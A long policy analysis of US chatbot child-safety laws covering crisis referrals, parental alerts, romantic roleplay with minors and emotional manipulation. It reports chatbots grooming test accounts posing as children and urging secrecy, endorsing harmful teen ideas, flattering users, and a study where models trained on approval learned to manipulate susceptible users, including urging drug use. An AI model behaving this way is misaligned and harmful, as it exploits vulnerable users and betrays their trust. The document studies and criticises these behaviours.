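One test of ChatGPT suggests that a company can advertise stronger protection while its product gives out fewer hotline numbers. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. Fowler (2026) gives the detailed results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. When clinicians had marked a prompt as warranting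 a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Some of these prompts concerned eating disorders, for which SB 243 requires no referral, so the figures aren't a rate of violations.

There is less evidence about real teenagers. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some respondents may have interpreted the question loosely, but even a much smaller share would be alarming.

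### What a count of referrals can show

Suppose one operator reports 2,000 referrals for the year and another reports 20,000. The table gives five possible explanations for the larger total, with invented numbers. Each explanation changes only one thing about the first operator.

| Operator | Users | Users expressing suicidal thoughts | Of these, users referred | False alarms | Notices per person | Total |
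| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First operator | 1 million | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Second, with more users | 10 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Second, with more distress | 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Second, with better detection | 1 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Second, with more false alarms | 1 million | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
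| Second, with repeated notices | 1 million | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 10 | 20,000 |

The public would see the same two totals whether the second operator had better detection or more false alarms. If its detection were better, it would reach 18,000 people in distress whom the first operator misses. More false alarms would mean showing hotline numbers to 18,000 people who were quoting song lyrics or writing crime fiction, without reaching anyone else in distress.

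Repeated notices alone could make one operator's referral total ten times another's. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, the same conversation would typically have produced one referral from Claude Opus 5.5 and about eleven from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Official totals might differ less, because the researchers counted any recommendation of outside help, including talking to a friend. In all five pairs of models they compared, the newer version was less persistent in recommending help, so an operator's total could fall after an update even if its users were just as distressed.

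SB 243 makes the ambiguity hard to resolve because an operator's report may include "only" the referral count and the descriptions of protocols. The operator can't add the number of users or the results of the evidence-based measurement that the same section requires. The descriptions may help a little, for instance if an operator explains that it sends one notice per conversation.

Reporting the count could also change what operators do. A company could detect fewer cases to avoid an embarrassing total, or answer every sad message with a hotline number to protect itself from lawsuits. Still, if a companion app with millions of regular users reported only a dozen referrals, its protocol would almost certainly not be working. The state would learn far more from the number of people referred, the number of users, and each product's results on a common set of test conversations.

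### Whether to tell parents

Parents can do things a chatbot can't, such as staying with a child overnight, locking away medicines or driving to a hospital. Many don't know they need to. Jason Jones and colleagues (2019) interviewed 5,137 adolescents and their parents and found that half of the parents of adolescents who had thought of killing themselves were unaware of it. Human therapists also generally break confidentiality when a young patient's life is in immediate danger, so alerting parents at that point would be consistent with existing practice.

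The alerts that exist so far are unreliable. OpenAI offers them to parents who link their accounts to a teenager's. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Fowler reports four alerts in the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. If alerts depend on that history, parents won't be alerted when a teenager mentions suicide for the first time.

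OpenAI disputes the findings. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company said that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, partly to avoid connecting a teenager to a "bad actor". It has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The identity check is a good reason for a delay on the first day, but the testers received no alerts on some accounts that had been linked for more than three hours.

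A more sensitive system would raise more false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That is 150 of every 100,000 users. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 users correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Showing those 1,000 people a hotline number would do little harm, but telling their families that a child may be suicidal would frighten many of them and lead some to ignore the next alert. It therefore makes sense for Adam's Law to set a higher threshold for alerts than for referrals.

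Alerts may also discourage teenagers from confiding in anyone. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that telling a health professional about self-harm will lead to a call to their parents. Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, and to tell them when a parent has been. This is honest, but a teenager who reads the warning can keep quiet or move to an app her parents don't know about.

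The most serious objection to notifying parents is that some teenagers are unsafe at home. Adam's Law requires notice to a parent only if it "does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child". If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight and that her father hits her, the operator should therefore connect her to a helpline instead of notifying a parent. The exception plainly covers violence and probably covers being thrown out of the house, but it probably doesn't cover parents who would only be angry and take away the phone.

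The exception works only if the operator can recognise the danger. If the girl has never mentioned her father's violence, the alert will go to him. The best argument for giving the operator a choice is that it can always choose the helpline when it isn't sure. Contacting an aunt or a school counsellor doesn't satisfy the duty, even if the girl has named one as the adult she trusts.

The duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm does not include the exception. It applies "if practicable", which ordinarily means feasible rather than safe. If the girl survives an attempt and tells the chatbot about it, the operator may have to inform a parent and may be able to reach only her father's account. A court might read the exception into this provision, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding the exception before July 2027.

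### The months before an emergency

A crisis protocol that refers suicidal users to a hotline can save lives. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) followed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines and found that their suicidal feelings eased during the call. The study had no comparison group, and many people who see a hotline number never call it. But a referral takes almost no effort to provide, and hardly anyone objects to it because of their views on raising children.

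The protocol does nothing for a 14-year-old who spends five months withdrawing into conversations with a chatbot, sleeps badly and stops seeing her friends, but never mentions death. Her case resembles the histories behind the lawsuits more than a sudden emergency does. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested how ten therapy and companion bots respond to this kind of decline by posing as three troubled teenagers who proposed harmful or unwise ideas. The bots endorsed 19 of 60 such proposals, and nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. A rule like SB 243's would not have required any of the bots to refer her to a crisis line, because wanting to stay in one's room is not an expression of suicidal thoughts.

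Extending the protocol to all sadness would be a mistake, since a teenager who gets a hotline number after every bad day will soon stop reading it. Suggesting a talk with a parent, friend or school counsellor is better at this stage. Adam's Law forbids a chatbot to discourage a child from telling an appropriate adult about health or safety concerns, but doesn't expressly require it to encourage the child to do so. Operators can evidently provide this encouragement, since Fowler found that ChatGPT recommended talking to a trusted adult more often after its teen mode launched, even though it named hotlines less often.

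## Romantic and sexual roleplay

Sewell Setzer developed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before his death, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of Adam's Law. A crisis protocol like SB 243's would have applied when he wrote about suicide, but not to the romance. Other clauses determine whether a chatbot may act as a minor's girlfriend or boyfriend, and most of them are about sex.

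In romantic roleplay, the chatbot acts as the user's romantic partner or as someone in love with the user. The conversation need not be sexual. The rules treat sexual images, sexual text, romance (such as telling a 14-year-old it is in love with her) and affection (such as saying only that it missed her) very differently, though people who want stricter rules often call all of these grooming.

### Images and direct statements in SB 243

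The signed text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct" for a user they know is a minor, or from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

The word "visual" excludes writing, so sexual roleplay in text with a 13-year-old falls outside the clause unless the chatbot also tells her that she should have sex. A court might treat an invitation within the story as a direct statement, but an operator would argue that one character was addressing another. Other laws against giving sexual material to minors still apply, but they generally require a person to have acted knowingly, which is hard to show when software wrote the words.

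SB 243 takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from section 2256 of title 18 of the US Code. The main list, in govinfo's *Definitions for chapter*, consists of actual or simulated acts such as intercourse and masturbation, and "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals. It does not include kissing or declarations of love.

In January 2026, Senator Padilla tried to close the gap for written material. His bill would have deleted "visual" and required operators to prevent sexually explicit material altogether, rather than take reasonable measures against it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that a coalition of industry groups objected that there were "no clear gaps" to fill. Written sexual roleplay is a clear gap, but the coalition's objection to the absolute duty was stronger, because one failure among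 millions of conversations would have broken the law however careful the operator had been. The bill passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly on 30 August.

### Text, romance and affection in the other rules

AB 1064 would have covered written content. The enrolled bill, as recorded by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have allowed children to use a companion chatbot only if it was not foreseeably capable of "erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child". It did not define "erotic", which normally covers more than the federal list of acts. An earlier draft defined companion chatbots partly by whether they had a persona that offered friendship, romance or sex, but the final prohibitions do not mention romance.

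The GUARD Act's sexual offence was rewritten in committee. The original version applied to a chatbot that posed a risk of "soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to make images of it. Because the offence depended on what the chatbot might lead the minor to do, it might not have covered a chatbot that narrated a sexual scene unprompted, but it might have covered one that asked an abused girl what had happened to her.

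The version that the U.S. Senate committee reported applies to a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or "erotically describes" or "erotically simulates" it to them. The word "erotically" distinguishes a sexual scene from a biology lesson. The offence also covers erotic visual material, which would include pictures made by the chatbot because the bill cites a section of the U.S. Code (2010) that counts computer-generated images as visual depictions. Both versions cover every AI chatbot, but a company commits the offence only if it knew of the problem or recklessly disregarded it. Neither version makes romance an offence, but under the reported bill persistent affection can make a chatbot a companion, and minors could not use companions at all.

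Adam's Law is the first of these texts to prohibit romance explicitly. From July 2027, under the text on GovBuddy, operators that admit minors must take reasonable measures against a chatbot "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". Legislators added this clause late. It is not among the prohibitions that the Assembly committee's staff listed on 1 July 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows amendments on 17 and 28 August. The staff analysis reported that CFT, a union of teachers and other school employees, wanted a ban on simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship". The signed law prohibits chatbots from expressing romantic interest or claiming to be capable of emotion, but it does not prohibit simulated friendship as such.

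Adam's Law is oddly weak on sexual content. It prohibits "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, but it defines obscenity by the California Penal Code's standard for adults. Under that standard, a work is obscene only if it describes sex in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. California also has a "harmful matter" standard, based on whether a work has serious value for minors. The Supreme Court has allowed states to apply a lower threshold to minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), but Adam's Law does not.

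The romance clause probably covers most sexual roleplay in which the chatbot plays the child's partner. Neither clause seems to cover a sexual scene between two fictional adults that is written for a 13-year-old but falls short of obscenity. Some explicit images may also no longer be expressly prohibited when SB 243's clause ends. The operator's general duty to reduce foreseeable risks might cover such cases, but only if the harm would be severe.

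The New York State Senate text of S9051B prohibits output "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. This covers a chatbot girlfriend, although the text does not mention romance. The law also prohibits "emotional appeals" and suggestions that the chatbot experiences human emotions, so it covers much ordinary affection. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the sponsor presented it as a ban on many of the ways chatbots create emotional connections with minors. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a summary by supporters, treats sexual content as one way to "simulate companionship."

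New York's sexual clause covers output that describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct, but it takes its definition of that conduct from a part of section 2256 that Congress wrote for computer-generated pictures. That part repeatedly uses the word "graphic", which federal law defines by what a viewer can observe. Nobody can observe anything in a written scene, so an operator could argue that the clause does not cover text, although a court would probably try to give the word "describe" some effect.

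In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a more permissive rule in a California ballot measure, which they later dropped. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required measures against romantic roleplay with children only if it involved sexually explicit content, instructed the child to engage in sexual conduct, or would "materially interfere with real-world relationships".

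| Text | Sexual images | Sexual text | Romance without sex | Affection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 | Yes | Only a direct statement that the minor should engage in sexual conduct | No | No |
| AB 1064 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GUARD Act offence as introduced | If the chatbot may lead a minor to make or send them | If the chatbot may lead a minor to describe or simulate sex | No | No |
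| GUARD Act offence as reported | Yes, if erotic | Yes, if erotic | No | No |
| Adam's Law | If obscene or abusive | If obscene or abusive, or if it expresses romantic interest in the child | Yes, if directed at the child | Only claims of emotion |
| New York S9051B | Yes | Probably, despite the borrowed definition | Yes, as a personal relationship | Mostly |

### Adults posing as children

Only a minority of teenagers seem to use chatbots for romance. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, about 8% had used an AI companion for romantic or flirtatious conversation. In October 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reported that 19% of high school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. That figure overstates how common these relationships are, because a whole class may know about the same one.

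Surveys do not show what the chatbots write, and outsiders can't read minors' conversations, so researchers have posed as children. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the parents' group ParentsTogether Action and the child safety organisation Heat Initiative created Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. The testers chose ten popular characters to suit each child and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They dropped those that gave only perfunctory replies and had further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the other 26.

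In about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 harmful interactions. They classified 296 of these as grooming and sexual exploitation, all by adult characters. These characters flirted with the supposed children, kissed them in the story and took part in simulated sexual activity. Several told the children to hide the relationships from their parents. One character, a 34-year-old art teacher, confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old called Olivia.

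The results show that popular characters would do this with users who had given a child's age both at registration and in the chat, but not how often real children encounter it. Each harmful reply counted separately, so one long romance could add dozens to the total, and no count of harmless replies is given. Some characters, such as "ISFP Boyfriend", had romantic premises. The testers also raised some sensitive subjects themselves. After the art teacher's confession, Olivia told him that she had a crush on him too and offered to change schools. An infatuated 12-year-old might well do the same, but many others would have left the chat.

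SB 243 would have covered few of the 296 instances, because they were text rather than images. The closest to being covered was a 21-year-old character's assurance to Olivia that being young didn't mean she couldn't be ready. That is encouragement, but an operator could argue that it wasn't "directly stating" that she should have sex.

Reports of chatbots engaging in romantic roleplay with children have less independent confirmation than they appear to. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children. California's staff analysis describes the letter's examples as reports from parents. But several match ParentsTogether Action's conversations almost exactly, including the 21-year-old character and the 12-year-old girl, so they probably describe the same invented children.

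In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of which took part in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days. That estimate is useful because it covers real users, but Meta decided what counted as sexual, and a small share of a very large number of replies could still affect many children.

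Nobody appears to have repeated ParentsTogether Action's test with the same method. Repeating it would require a fixed script, a random sample of characters and a count of all replies. The test would also need to include general assistants, because Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots.

### The case for banning romance

Supporters of a ban usually begin with grooming. An adult who grooms a child flatters her, tells her nobody else would understand their relationship, and asks her to keep it secret. Characters in the test did all of these things. ParentsTogether Action also compares one character's request to move to a "private chat" with a common technique of sexual predators.

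The resemblance is strong, but a chatbot can't meet the child and abuse her in person. Any harm has to come from the conversation itself, for example through shame, or from what it teaches her to accept from real adults. Both are plausible, but neither has been tested in minors who used chatbots. Before legislators added the romance clause, California's staff defended their bill by arguing that most of the content it covered could make an adult liable if he said it to a child. That argument holds for sexual talk, but a chatbot can also play a 16-year-old, and a 16-year-old boy does nothing wrong by telling a girl his age that he loves her.

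The comparison with grooming therefore supports a ban on adult characters courting children better than it supports a ban on all romance. None of the rules makes this distinction, and one that did might not work, because chatbots can get their characters' ages wrong. In the test, an 18-year-old character told a 14-year-old that they were a year apart, and another character replied as if she were not an adult.

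A further premise is that a chatbot partner never refuses and has no needs of its own. Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, whom the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes at length, ask why people would accept the give and take of a relationship "when we can simply take". This matters more in romance than in friendship, because consent depends on being able to hear a refusal and accept it. The characters in the test did express needs of a sort, complaining of loneliness and growing impatient, but more conversation always satisfied them. A company could design a partner that disagreed and sometimes said no, so this premise supports rules about how a chatbot partner behaves as much as a ban.

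Romantic roleplay may also shape what teenagers expect from real partners. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician who advised on the study, worries that the unequal relationships in the test, such as teacher and student, could set "problematic norms about intimacy and boundaries". The closest evidence comes from older media. Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg (2016) reviewed twenty years of research on adolescents and pornography and found that users had more permissive sexual attitudes and tended to hold stronger gender stereotypes, but the studies could not establish whether the pornography use or the attitudes came first. Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan (2011) reanalysed data that had seemed to show that sexual media led teenagers to have sex earlier, and the effect disappeared when they compared teenagers who were similar to begin with. It is only a guess that a chatbot could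 have more influence than a film because it responds to the user personally.

The last premise is that the company benefits when the user comes back. After Olivia stopped replying, she received several emails urging her to return to the art teacher. A profit motive gives the company a reason to leave a harmful design alone, but it doesn't prove that the design is harmful, since publishers also sell love stories to teenagers. Banning the emails would remove some of the pressure on the child without banning romantic roleplay.

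No published study appears to have followed minors who had romantic relationships with chatbots to see how their later relationships went. There are no experiments either, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one that assigned minors to romantic roleplay with a chatbot. The case for a ban rests on analogies with human abusers and older media, and on tests that involved no children.

### What adolescents learn from romance and fantasy

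Romance is an ordinary part of growing up. Using a large American survey from the 1990s, Karen Carver, Kara Joyner and Richard Udry found that 36% of 13-year-olds and 70% of 17-year-olds had been in a romantic relationship in the previous 18 months. Erik Erikson thought that adolescents fall in love partly to find out who they are, by seeing themselves through another person, and that this is why young couples talk so much. A chatbot can talk with a teenager, but it is doubtful that it can offer another person's view if it mostly reflects what the user wants to hear.

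A chatbot boyfriend doesn't necessarily replace something better for a 13-year-old, because real relationships carry risks too. Joyner and Udry (2000) found that adolescents who became romantically involved had a larger increase in depression over a year than those who did not, and the difference was greater for girls.

Many teenagers also practise romance through crushes on people they will never meet. Rachel Karniol (2001) studied Israeli girls who idolised male celebrities and argued that these crushes gave them a safe outlet for romantic feelings before they started dating. The crushes are safe partly because the celebrity never talks to the girl, so he can't ask her to keep a secret or complain that she is neglecting him. This research is a good reason to leave teenagers free to read, write and imagine romance, but it is much less informative about a chatbot partner that takes the initiative.

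### Five conversations

The table shows how each law or proposal would probably apply to five conversations with a minor. The GUARD Act column uses the reported version. In that column, "offence" means the sexual offence, and access depends on whether the chatbot counts as a companion.

| Conversation | SB 243 | AB 1064 | GUARD Act | Adam's Law | New York S9051B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
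| A 16-year-old co-writes a love story | Allowed | Allowed unless erotic | No offence unless erotic; no access if the chatbot plays a lasting character | Allowed unless a character courts the user | Narration allowed; playing a human character prohibited |
| A 15-year-old rehearses asking someone out | Allowed | Allowed | No offence; access uncertain | Coaching allowed; playing a classmate who says yes prohibited | Coaching allowed; playing a classmate prohibited |
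| A gay teenager has no one to talk to | Allowed | Allowed | No offence; his confidences may make the chatbot a companion | Listening allowed; acting as his boyfriend prohibited | Replies allowed; a personal relationship prohibited |
| A teenager asks for sex education | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful |
| The chatbot says "I missed you" | Allowed | Allowed | No offence; persistent affection ends access | Probably prohibited as a claim of emotion | Prohibited |

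Adam's Law may treat a love story written for a girl differently depending on its pronouns. If the assistant writes that Daniel took Clara's hand, it is describing one character's interest in another. If the girl makes herself the heroine and the assistant writes "I took your hand", it is arguably simulating romantic interest in a child, even if the rest of the story is the same.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy wants to practise asking a classmate to a dance and has the chatbot play her. The chatbot may play her turning him down, but if she accepts because she likes him, it has simulated romantic interest in him, which the rule does not allow. The duty is only to take "reasonable measures", so a court might tolerate an exercise that the boy asked for. A cautious operator would probably block it anyway, although the American Academy of Pediatrics counts rehearsal among the possible benefits of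 chatbots. S9051B is stricter because it appears to prohibit the chatbot from playing any human character, so the exercise would break it even if she turned him down.

A gay teenager could lose the most under the GUARD Act. Telling a chatbot about a crush is an emotional disclosure, which could help classify the chatbot as a companion, and the Act would bar him from using one. New York would let the chatbot answer him but not draw on what he had confided the day before. Access alone may not help him much, however. In ParentsTogether Action's test, a character called "Lesbian Hotline" told a 13-year-old that she could change her sexual orientation and that there was nothing wrong with conversion therapy camps. The exchange was not romantic or sexually explicit, so the rules on roleplay would not have covered it.

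Most of the texts don't restrict sex education, because a factual answer is neither erotic nor obscene. The exception is New York, where a chatbot that explains how to use a condom is arguably describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct, even if the user is 17 and can legally consent to sex. The borrowed definition may be narrow enough to protect the answer, but an operator facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation might still refuse to give it. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* avoided this problem by excluding "educational or healthcare-related content" from its definition of sexually explicit conduct. New York's attorney general could clarify the point in regulations.

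"I missed you" is not romantic, and a grandmother might say it to a child of any age. Adam's Law probably prohibits chatbots from saying it to minors because missing someone is an emotion, and New York prohibits it more clearly. The objection to the remark is that the chatbot didn't miss anyone and that the child may feel guilty for being away.

### A view of development or a proxy for one

SB 243 uses sexual content as a poor proxy for a harmful relationship. It takes its definition from Section 2256, part of a chapter of federal law on the sexual exploitation of children. Much of that chapter concerns pictures and mainly protects the children shown in them, whereas a child using a chatbot is the reader. Courts can apply the definition fairly easily, but an operator can comply with the law and still leave the child in a harmful relationship. Character.AI's filter went further than SB 243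 requires when it blocked the art teacher's attempt to begin a sexual scene, but he and Olivia then went on discussing how they could be together.

AB 1064 also used erotic content as a proxy for harm to development, although its findings describe a broader problem. According to the findings, products that are always available and always affirming speed up attachment, "distorting normal social development". The bill's prohibitions cover erotic interactions but do not mention love.

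Constitutional law helps explain why lawmakers prefer to regulate sexual content. *Ginsberg* lets states restrict minors' access to sexual material that adults may buy, but the Supreme Court refused to create a similar exception for violence in the video games case, and none exists for romance. If courts treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, California may have to defend its romance clause with evidence of harm to minors that nobody has yet collected. The Assembly committee's staff believe the First Amendment does not protect an AI system operating on its own, but no authoritative ruling has settled the question.

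The romance clause in Adam's Law expresses a view of child development, because it treats a company's product as an unsuitable boyfriend or girlfriend for a child even when nothing sexual happens. It doesn't prescribe whom teenagers should love or when, and they can still read and write love stories. It therefore protects the conditions in which children develop rather than promoting one idea of a good relationship. The case for the clause is good for 10-year-olds, who lose little by waiting, but weaker for 17-year-olds. The clause treats both ages the same, although the law relaxes its rules on parental blocking and memory at 16.

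The dropped ballot measure's reference to interference with real-world relationships came closest to describing the developmental concern. But an operator can't see whether a girl has stopped talking to a boy in her class unless she mentions it. A ban on courtship is easier to follow, and it would be better with an exception for stories and rehearsals that the minor requests. The exception would need limits, because the art teacher was also a character in a story. It could end with the conversation and exclude sexual content, requests for secrecy and messages asking the user to come back. The boy could then rehearse a conversation in which his classmate says yes, without the character messaging him the next morning.

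## Emotional dependence and manipulation

A companion chatbot can make a child feel guilty for leaving, or praise everything she does, even when the conversation isn't romantic. An earlier version of California's SB 243 had a clause about such techniques, which came closer than any other part of the bill to protecting healthy development. According to an April 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, the clause would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users on an unpredictable schedule, or from urging them to use it more or reply more often. The signed law contains no such duty.

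### How SB 243 lost its engagement clause

The first half of the clause drew on a psychology finding from the 1950s, when Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner showed that pigeons keep pecking at a key for longer when food arrives unpredictably than when it arrives every time. Slot machines pay out on the same principle. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots is close to* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch report, describes similar rewards in companion apps, such as special messages, storylines, and rare responses or new personalities that users can unlock. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill partly because such rewards can lead to compulsive use.

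In a July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, Assembly privacy staff thought the clause would cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". A floor analysis for the Legislature, which BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025) dates to 2 September, still listed the clause first among the bill's major provisions. The Assembly removed the clause when it amended the bill on 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued OpenAI.

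Hardly anyone remarked on the deletion. The California Legislature's next floor analysis summarised the recent amendments without mentioning it. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over four other changes. On 11 September, a Senate analysis said that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill but still reprinted EFF's objection to the deleted clause.

None of these documents gives a reason. EFF had argued that the clause restricted speech, that the state would need a compelling justification for it, and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify restricting what adults could use. Senator Josh Becker, the bill's joint author, defended the amended bill as a whole, telling TechCrunch that it addressed the harms without requiring anything technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing".

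Two facts weaken the free-speech explanation. When California Assembly judiciary staff examined the bill's constitutional problems in July, their own doubts concerned the reports and notices, not this clause. The September amendments also limited several other duties to users known to be minors, and limiting this clause in the same way would have answered EFF's point about adults.

The clause's breadth was probably a bigger problem. A maths tutor that suggests one more exercise is encouraging increased usage. A language model's replies also vary, so a user who gets an especially warm answer after the fifth message one day and the twelfth the next has arguably received an unpredictable reward. Legislators could have written a narrower rule, such as a ban on messages meant to bring back a child who has left.

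### Attachment, dependence, manipulation and flattery

A child who is emotionally attached to a chatbot turns to it for comfort and misses it when it's unavailable. Small children form similar attachments to blankets and stuffed animals, usually without harm.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that it displaces other people or the user finds it hard to stop. Manipulation means influencing a person by getting around their judgement instead of appealing to it, for example through guilt or a false claim of need. Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is praise or agreement that pleases the user whether or not it is deserved.

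Attachment, dependence, manipulation and flattery can each occur without the others. A teenager can be attached to a chatbot and still see her friends every day. She can become dependent on an honest chatbot because it answers at 2 a.m., when people don't. A chatbot can manipulate someone on the first evening, before any bond has formed, and it can flatter a student about an essay without her becoming attached to the chatbot or dependent on it.

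A law that regulates what chatbots write can prohibit manipulation and flattery directly, because they appear in transcripts that an operator or a court can check. Attachment and dependence are conditions of the child, and the evidence for them, such as unreturned calls or lost sleep, is mostly outside the transcript. The law might reduce dependence, but it can't prohibit it directly.

### How training produces flattery and manipulation

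Developers train a chatbot to predict text. People then compare or rate its replies, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If people tend to prefer agreement to correction, the chatbot becomes more agreeable, even though nobody intended it to flatter.

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, four days after releasing it. When one user reported stopping their medication, ChatGPT had replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

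Companies can also select replies for retention, meaning whether users stay and come back. Robert Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict which replies would keep users chatting on Chai, a companion app. The app then generated several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Some of that gain may have come from better conversation. But a score based on retention doesn't distinguish a reply that interests the user from one that makes her feel guilty about leaving.

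Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. California's staff quote one of the study's outputs, in which a chatbot urges a simulated user, a recovering addict called Pedro, to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. The example shows what this kind of training can do, not what a product on the market did. Testing could still miss such behavior in a real product, because a chatbot that behaves well with the average tester may behave differently with a lonely 13-year-old.

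Supporters of Adam's Law disagree with some researchers about whether chatbots' flattery is deliberate. In a July 2026 analysis for the California Legislature, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy calls it "a curated design choice", while research quoted by the staff describes it as inadvertent. Both can be right, since flattery can arise by accident and a company that measures it and leaves it in place has still made a choice. The difference could matter in court because Adam's Law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

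### How the idea returned

The April 2025 version of AB 1064 would have prohibited companion chatbots likely to cause a child "to develop an ongoing emotional attachment" or to manipulate the child's behaviour in harmful ways. This test would have been very hard to apply, because attachment is often harmless and a company can't easily predict it.

The version that reached Newsom had two narrower clauses. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the bill as a ban on offering companions to children unless they met certain conditions. Among these, the chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, or of optimising engagement in a way that overrode the bill's other safeguards. An operator could therefore still optimise for engagement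 without limit within those safeguards.

The validation clause would have applied to a chatbot that agreed with a girl that skipping meals was healthy, but probably not to one that agreed her best friend was worthless, because that is an opinion and puts nobody in danger.

A test of what a chatbot is foreseeably "capable of" also works badly for flattery. Every large language model will sometimes agree when it shouldn't, so a strict court could have found that none were allowed for minors. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, warning that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. Connecticut's 2026 law uses a similar test for its list of harmful interactions. Such a test makes more sense for conduct that an operator can almost eliminate, such as sexual roleplay, than for conduct that is a matter of degree.

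Adam's Law avoids this difficulty by requiring only "reasonable measures". From July 2027, under the text on GovBuddy, operators that admit minors must take such measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or an appropriate adult about health or safety concerns
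- claiming to understand the child because of "a special or unique relationship"
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to hide her use or get around parental controls.

The flattery item changed most during drafting. In April 2026, the bill targeted "overly sycophantic responses", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. By July, it defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It prohibited sycophancy only when it was likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy, a test borrowed from California's privacy law. Industry groups called the definition subjective, and the committee's staff suggested clarifying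 it. LegiScan records two sets of amendments in August, and the signed law refers to praise and context instead.

The new wording is easier to apply because a judge can read the conversation instead of having to find out what the company was optimising for. But removing the old definition also removed the bill's only reference to engagement as a motive. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for a ban on variable or unpredictable rewards for children, which would have restored much of what SB 243 lost. The signed law has no such ban. If an app lets a 13-year-old unlock a rare character after a random number of messages, it breaks none of the rules on the list. The operator's general duty to reduce risks might apply, but it covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe.

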